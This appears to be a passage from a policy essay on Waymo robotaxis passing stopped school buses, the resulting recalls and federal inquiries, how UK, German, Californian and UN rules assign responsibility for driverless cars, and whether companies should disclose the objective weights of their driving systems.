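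School districts supplied much of the evidence. Cameras on Austin school buses recorded the violations, and by late November the district had documented 19 and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about the request, asking whether it had complied, whether it had fixed the software, and whether it planned a recall.

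In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that it had designed its cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In some cases a car stopped for a bus, calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The feature already existed, but the problem appeared only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

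A car should make way for a bus out of consideration, and it has to predict what others will do. But the parts of the software that handled these two tasks together made a car drive past children boarding a bus. Philosophers call it the *problem of many hands* when blame is hard to assign because several people each contributed to a harm. The company is still responsible for testing the parts together.

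Waymo's own monitoring detected the 22 September event, the first that the company later linked to the defect. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October an internal safety committee approved an urgent fix, which reached every affected car by 17 November. On 2 December another internal board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the defect.

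The fix was meant to stop cars from prioritising making way for other vehicles over staying still for a school bus. This resembles a change in a ranking of objectives, but the recall report doesn't link the behaviour to a reward. Waymo trains its driving system partly by reinforcement learning, so a reward could have played a part, but the feature could equally have been hand-written. The California State Assembly briefing describes only the company's wider record, and none of the regulators' published accounts establishes whether a reward was involved.

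### A wrong answer from Michigan

The violations continued, and Austin had documented 23 by late January 2026 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, described one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus that was picking up students. Its system prompted a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

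The assistant gave the wrong answer, but Waymo designed a procedure in which one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. How much blame the assistant deserves also depends on the quality of the video, the training and the time available, and the NTSB's preliminary account covers none of these. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause. Lung and Carlson (2026) point out in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that it can recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

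Five other vehicles passed the bus that morning. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told reporters that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Even if he is right about the average, Waymo still has to explain why its cars kept passing buses after it had reported a fix.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also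 wants to know what caused the later incidents. The January case suggests that at least some of these incidents had a different cause from the one Waymo fixed.

### Whom the law holds responsible

The Waymo case involved a manufacturer, an operator and a remote assistant, though the first two were the same company. Laws on driverless cars differ in how they divide duties among such parties:

| Law | Who answers for the driving | What authorities can examine |
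|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | An authorised company | Evidence that the car drives safely and legally |
| Germany | Manufacturer, owner and technical supervisor, with separate duties | Safety documents and stored driving data |
| California | The manufacturer that holds the permit | A safety case, and driving data after a violation |
| UN rules | The manufacturer seeking approval | Safety management, design documents and tests |

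Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every self-driving car needs an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for how the car drives. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. Regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation, and withholding information relevant to safety can be a crime. The government must publish safety principles that aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

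Under the Act, the person in the driving seat, called the *user-in-charge*, does not commit an offence because of how the car drives while it is driving itself, but they must still take over when it properly signals them to. This makes it harder for a company to shift the blame onto its customer. A separate law from 2018 requires the insurer to compensate injured people first and then lets it try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

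Germany's 2021 law, whose section 1e also puts human life first, requires a human *technical supervisor* for each driverless car. The supervisor doesn't watch the road continuously but must be able to switch the car off and approve certain manoeuvres. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to the supervisor. For example, a car stuck behind a broken-down van could propose crossing the solid line.

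The car must also refuse a manoeuvre the supervisor chooses if it would endanger anyone. A rule like this might have helped in Austin, because it prevents a remote human's mistake from causing harm on its own, provided the car recognises the danger. Compensation doesn't depend on blaming the supervisor, since the vehicle's owner is generally liable whether or not anybody was at fault.

### California's notices

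Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The DMV can then request video and records of the car's speed, braking and steering commands.

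A notice is much weaker than a ticket. It has no set penalty, and according to the California State Assembly briefing, police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the agency depends on the company to report its own violation. Under the statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice also doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe. An earlier version of the bill would have held manufacturers liable in traffic court. The Judicial Council of California opposed it in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024* (2024), arguing that the court process would not work in practice.

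The DMV has stronger powers over permits. Before 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also limit a company's fleet size or restrict when, in what weather or on what types of road it can operate. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had entered active construction zones. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a recall but had not yet finished the remedy, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times).

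Companies also have to show that their cars are safe before deployment. They must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious injury shows only that the rate is probably below one per 27,000 kilometres. The state must therefore rely much more on the written safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

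A further California law, signed in September 2026, will add local penalties for blocking emergency operations and stricter rules for remote staff from July 2028. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) also covers the federal government's new strategy for automated vehicles, which creates no binding duties but includes plans for a first step towards rules on how well the driving systems must perform.

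### United Nations rules

UN vehicle regulations apply in countries that choose to adopt them, and those countries generally recognise each other's approvals. Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires manufacturers to let the approval authority inspect confidential design material. The car must also record when the system was in control, so investigators can tell whether the software or the human was driving.

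A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems went through a working party in January 2026 and was due for a vote that June. The draft would require manufacturers to manage safety throughout a system's life, present a safety case, pass tests on tracks and public roads, and report problems after release. These requirements could reveal a bad trade-off through its effects without requiring the company to state the trade-off as a number.

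### Whether companies should disclose their weights

None of these laws requires a company to publish its objectives or the weights, limits and rankings that combine them. An authority reviewing a safety case could ask about them, but a company can describe its hazards and test results in detail without stating how much delay it would accept to prevent an injury.

The main argument for disclosure is that the people at risk never agreed to the trade-off. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that, according to the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Blad reported that NHTSA is also examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

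The comparison with a human driver starts when the child appears, but the car had chosen its speed before that. Perhaps 17 miles per hour was reasonable past a double-parked car near a school, or the car should have slowed further. An outsider could judge this better by knowing any limit the company had set on risk to a hidden pedestrian. A published ranking might also have prompted someone to ask why making way for a bus could override waiting for it.

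Companies can reasonably object that weights are easy to misread. In the grid-world car trained by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, safety had the highest priority but the lowest weight. A full reward is also hard to interpret without the simulator, the discount factor and any safety filter added afterwards. A policy that learned by imitation may have no weights to publish. If the law covered only rewards, a company could move an awkward trade-off into its training data or its filter. Rivals could copy a published design, and other drivers might cut in more often if they knew exactly how readily a car gives way.

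Disclosure could also discourage companies from working out their trade-offs. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a car maker more severely if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A company that expects this may prefer not to know how heavily its reward function penalizes an injury. The law could reduce this incentive by requiring every company to make the calculation and by treating ignorance of the result as a separate failure.

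The objections to publishing a complete reward are stronger than those to showing it to a regulator. UN Regulation 157 already gives authorities confidential access to design material, and the same arrangement could cover objectives, weights and filters, with an update whenever any of them changes. The public could receive the figures that are easier to interpret, such as the highest risk the car may impose on a pedestrian and the measured injuries for each group of road users. Pedestrians, who can't negotiate with an approaching car, could then at least object to the risk limit before cars using it drive on their streets.
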